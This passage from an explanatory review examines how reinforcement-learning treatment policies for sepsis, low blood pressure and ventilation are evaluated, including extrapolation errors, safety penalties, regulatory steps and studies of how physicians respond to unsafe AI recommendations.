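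Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the model fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against a real rate of 22.5%, and the average stay was 14.51 windows, against 14.42. The averages matched closely, but Ji and colleagues later found that the distributions of stay lengths did not. Real stays clustered around a typical length, while simulated stays were most often short and became steadily rarer as they got longer. The model tended to end stays too early, which the averages did not show.

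Both sides agreed that the system should not yet be used to treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly as a medical device. Three of its developers had co-written *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) with some of the field's critics. That paper warns that improperly used AI can repeat bad practice.

### Other policies for sepsis and low blood pressure

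The clearest clinical example of extrapolation is still the sepsis policy that recommended minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure. Gottesman and colleagues write that doctors "rarely or never" chose this treatment for such patients, so even here the records may have contained a few examples of it.

The same researchers trained another policy that could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than the doctors. According to Gottesman and colleagues, the policy had learned to identify patients who needed more care but had only one treatment to give them. When they added fluid and vasopressors to the choices, the overuse disappeared. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* suggests instead that the overuse might be an extrapolation error, because the data may not have shown the harm of such an aggressive policy. Gottesman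 and colleagues' simpler explanation is more convincing, since adding treatments leaves fewer records for each combination and should have made an extrapolation error worse.

Restricting a policy to common treatments does not guarantee good advice either. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 15,653 intensive care stays for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom doctors had treated in different ways. They found 19 groups in which doctors had chosen at least two of the four options (no treatment, fluid, vasopressor, or both) for more than ten patients each. The policy made recommendations only for these groups and otherwise followed usual practice.

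This restriction made the policy easier to evaluate. Its effective sample size was between 705 and 785, depending on the reward, compared with about 1,000 for the doctors' own policy. The restriction also left few enough recommendations that clinicians could examine them one by one, and many made medical sense.

In the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, however, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Doctors were divided about how to treat these patients, so the advice did not come from a gap in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the program found little benefit in any treatment because the patients were so ill that most died whatever the doctors did.

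For two other groups, the policy recommended giving fluid and vasopressor together even though the patients had already received high doses. Doctors were more hesitant, possibly because more fluid could enter the lungs of patients who already needed a lot of oxygen. The combination was familiar in both groups, but its safety depended on earlier treatment, and the policy seems to have given that less weight than the doctors did.

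Design choices can also change a policy's recommendations drastically. Zou and colleagues studied policies for dosing two vasopressors, norepinephrine and vasopressin. One version could change the norepinephrine dose by at most 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute at a time. It recommended vasopressin in 12.4% of decisions, compared with 38.8% for the doctors. A version with a limit of 0.2 recommended vasopressin in 97.3% of decisions. The two versions also differed slightly in how pessimistic they were, but the patients were the same.

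Vasopressin is common enough in these records to pass any check that looks at one drug at a time. But the study's agreement figures cover each drug separately, so they do not show how often doctors had given vasopressin with the recommended dose of norepinephrine.

*Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that sepsis policies were similarly sensitive. Changing the input variables, the length of the time windows, the reward or just the random starting point could significantly change their recommendations. When a policy gives strange advice, it makes sense to retrain it with a few of these changes before looking for a medical explanation.

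### Testing the AI Clinician for dangerous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician against four decisions that they considered dangerous. The group included several of the system's original developers. They followed a method from safety engineering called AMLAS, which starts with the harm to prevent and derives requirements for the model from it. They chose the four decisions using expert opinion and the medical literature:

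| Dangerous decision | Recorded situations where it was possible | How often doctors made it there |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

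Doctors made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times, about 7% less often. It did better than the doctors on every decision except withholding fluid from patients who seemed to have too little, where the difference was not statistically significant. The significance test treats every recorded point as independent, although each patient contributes many, so the differences are probably less certain than the test results imply.

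Doctors may have had good reasons for some of these choices. They left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and experts disagree on the exact threshold for dangerously low pressure.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward wherever the records showed a doctor making one of the four decisions. The new policy recommended these decisions 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors made them. Forbidding the four decisions would have prevented all 18,929 recommendations, but it would also have ruled them out when doctors had good reason to tolerate low blood pressure.

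Like Wanjari's penalty, this penalty applies only to decisions that appear in the data. Doctors had made each of the four decisions at least 356 times, so the program had many examples to learn from.

The four decisions are also a weak test of how the two drugs act together. Only one involves both drugs, and that decision is to withhold both. None involves two doses that are each acceptable alone but harmful together. The four also leave out sudden changes in dose from one window to the next, which can be dangerous because norepinephrine wears off within minutes.

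The retrained policy had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly. But if the study kept the AI Clinician's original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives and 0 would mean that half die, whereas about 22% of patients in the Boston records died. With estimates this far from reality, the difference between 99.5 and 90 is weak evidence of how much the penalty would harm patients.

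### Ventilators, where doctors choose several settings at once

Ventilation gives a policy many more combinations than the sepsis grid does. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1.25 million hours of records from 12,572 patients in Europe and the United States. Its policy chooses six settings: the control mode, the number of breaths per minute, the volume of each breath, the pressure that drives it, the pressure that remains in the lungs between breaths, and the share of oxygen in the air.

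Clinicians divided each setting into ranges, which gave 26,880 combinations. The researchers then kept only the 1,870 (7%) that appeared in the data. They argue that this removes unsafe combinations because doctors avoid them. For example, very small breaths with very little oxygen could starve the organs of oxygen.

Nobody judged the 25,010 removed combinations individually. Some are surely dangerous, while others are probably harmless and never came up. Forbidding both kinds is a reasonable default for a first system.

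The filter applies to the whole database, so a combination that a doctor used once, for a patient with unusual lungs, remains available for every patient. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may still propose unsafe settings if they appear in the data, and they plan to work with clinicians to identify such settings. Their comparison does not include a version without the filter, so it does not show how much the filter improved safety.

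One of the policies uses an additive model to estimate the value of the remaining combinations, although ventilator settings interact. The air a patient receives per minute is the volume of each breath multiplied by the number of breaths per minute. Raising the volume from 300 to 600 ml adds 3 litres a minute at 10 breaths per minute, but 6 litres at 20. In an additive model, the larger volume changes the estimated value by the same amount at either rate. The filter stops the policy from choosing a combination that nobody used, but the model can still rank the remaining 1,870 wrongly.

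The study compares this policy with two that can choose exact values for the continuous settings. One uses implicit Q-learning. The other, EDAC, trains a group of networks and lowers a value when they disagree about it. In both columns of the table, higher is better:

| Policy | Estimated value | Similarity to recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −8.83 | – |
| Implicit Q-learning | −6.90 | −0.38 |
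| Additive, with conservative Q-learning | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

In the table, policies with higher estimated values agree less with what doctors did. Extrapolation would produce this pattern, because the values come from fitted Q-evaluation, which can overestimate unfamiliar decisions. But a policy that really improved on the doctors would also have to differ from them, so the table alone can't show whether the higher values reflect better treatment or extrapolation error. Yousuf and colleagues think clinicians are more likely to adopt the implicit Q-learning policy because it stays closest to their own decisions.

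The additive policy's low similarity score may come from how its output was converted to exact settings, rather than from strange combinations. The policy outputs a range for each setting, and the researchers replaced each range with the most common value in it. The same conversion lowered the implicit Q-learning policy's score from −0.38 to −35.99, and picking values at random within each range lowered it to −2,452.91. Doctors would choose more sensibly than at random, but if a system shows them only a range, they could still choose exact settings that its evaluation did not cover.

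Checking one setting at a time would have missed much of the difference between the policies. The trained policy's breath volumes had a similar overall distribution to the doctors'. But a similarity score for breath volume that accounts for the patient and the other settings was −11.77 for implicit Q-learning and −167.77 for EDAC.

The study also lends some support to the complaint that a reward based on survival ignores the patient's vital signs. With such a reward, the learned values had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how well blood pressure, oxygen and other measurements stayed within safe ranges. Adding a reward for safe ranges raised the correlation only to 0.04, because the survival reward was much larger. When the researchers replaced survival with the number of days off the ventilator, which also reflects deaths, the correlation rose to 0.37.

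### What doctors do with unsafe advice

All these systems are meant to advise a doctor, who can reject a dangerous recommendation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) observed 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by an experimenter. The physicians chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, then saw a recommendation on a screen with four kinds of explanation and could change their doses. The researchers had made up the recommendations, some safe and some unsafe, so the experiment tested the physicians and not a learned policy.

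The table shows the average distance between the final dose and the recommended one:

| | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (ml per hour) | 171 | 155 |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Physicians chose vasopressor doses far from the unsafe recommendations. Their fluid doses were about as close to the unsafe recommendations as to the safe ones, which would be worrying if they followed both equally. But this measure may be too coarse to show whether they rejected the unsafe fluid advice, because the doses they chose before seeing any advice already differed from the group's average by 217 ml per hour.

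The explanations did not clearly help. Eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ratings were unrelated to how much physicians looked at the explanations. Doctors' opinions of an explanation are therefore not reliable evidence that it protects patients.

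Festor, Nagendran and colleagues used a similar simulated ward in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). They argue that safety depends as much on human decisions as on the technology.

These experiments tested a fairly easy case, because intensive care physicians often give fluid and norepinephrine and know the normal doses. A new combination of several drugs, each at an ordinary dose, would probably be harder for them to recognise as dangerous, because they would have no experience with it.

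### How close these systems are to patients

Learned treatment policies are still mostly at the research stage. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses. It endorses decision support for now, but calls for stronger evidence before any system acts without supervision. The evidence has advanced less than one might expect since 2020, when Liu and colleagues called for tests in real clinical settings.

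Yousuf and colleagues planned to study their ventilation system prospectively, by following new patients instead of relying on old records. The study was due to begin in 2025 at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland. They say randomised trials will have to confirm any benefit.

Their system may count as a medical device under European law even though it only makes recommendations, so they intend to design the trials according to the EU's Medical Device Regulation and ISO 14155, an international standard for testing medical devices on people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has proposed a framework that covers an AI system's whole life, including evidence of safety before sale. Festor and colleagues report that regulators see a need for better guidance on showing that such systems are safe.

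A prospective study can begin by recording the policy's recommendations without showing them to doctors. Researchers could then count how often the policy recommends an unsupported combination for new patients, without putting those patients at risk. They would not learn what the combination does, because the patients would still receive the treatment their doctors chose.

None of these studies documents a patient harmed by an unobserved combination that a learned policy recommended. This is weak evidence of safety, because the policies were tested on old records and the physicians in the simulated wards treated a mannequin. Such harm would also be hard to detect in a hospital, because many intensive care patients die even under good treatment and one more death would not stand out. To investigate such a death, the hospital would need a record of what the system recommended, what the doctor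 intended to do before seeing the recommendation, and what the patient received.

### Evidence from outside medicine

The experiments with robots, mazes and StarCraft in earlier sections all took place in simulators, where a harmful combination lowers the score and the researchers can start again. They are good evidence of how a policy comes to choose such a combination, but not of how often this would happen with a car, a power grid or a chemical plant. Human operators in those settings also avoid dangerous combinations, so there are few records of them.
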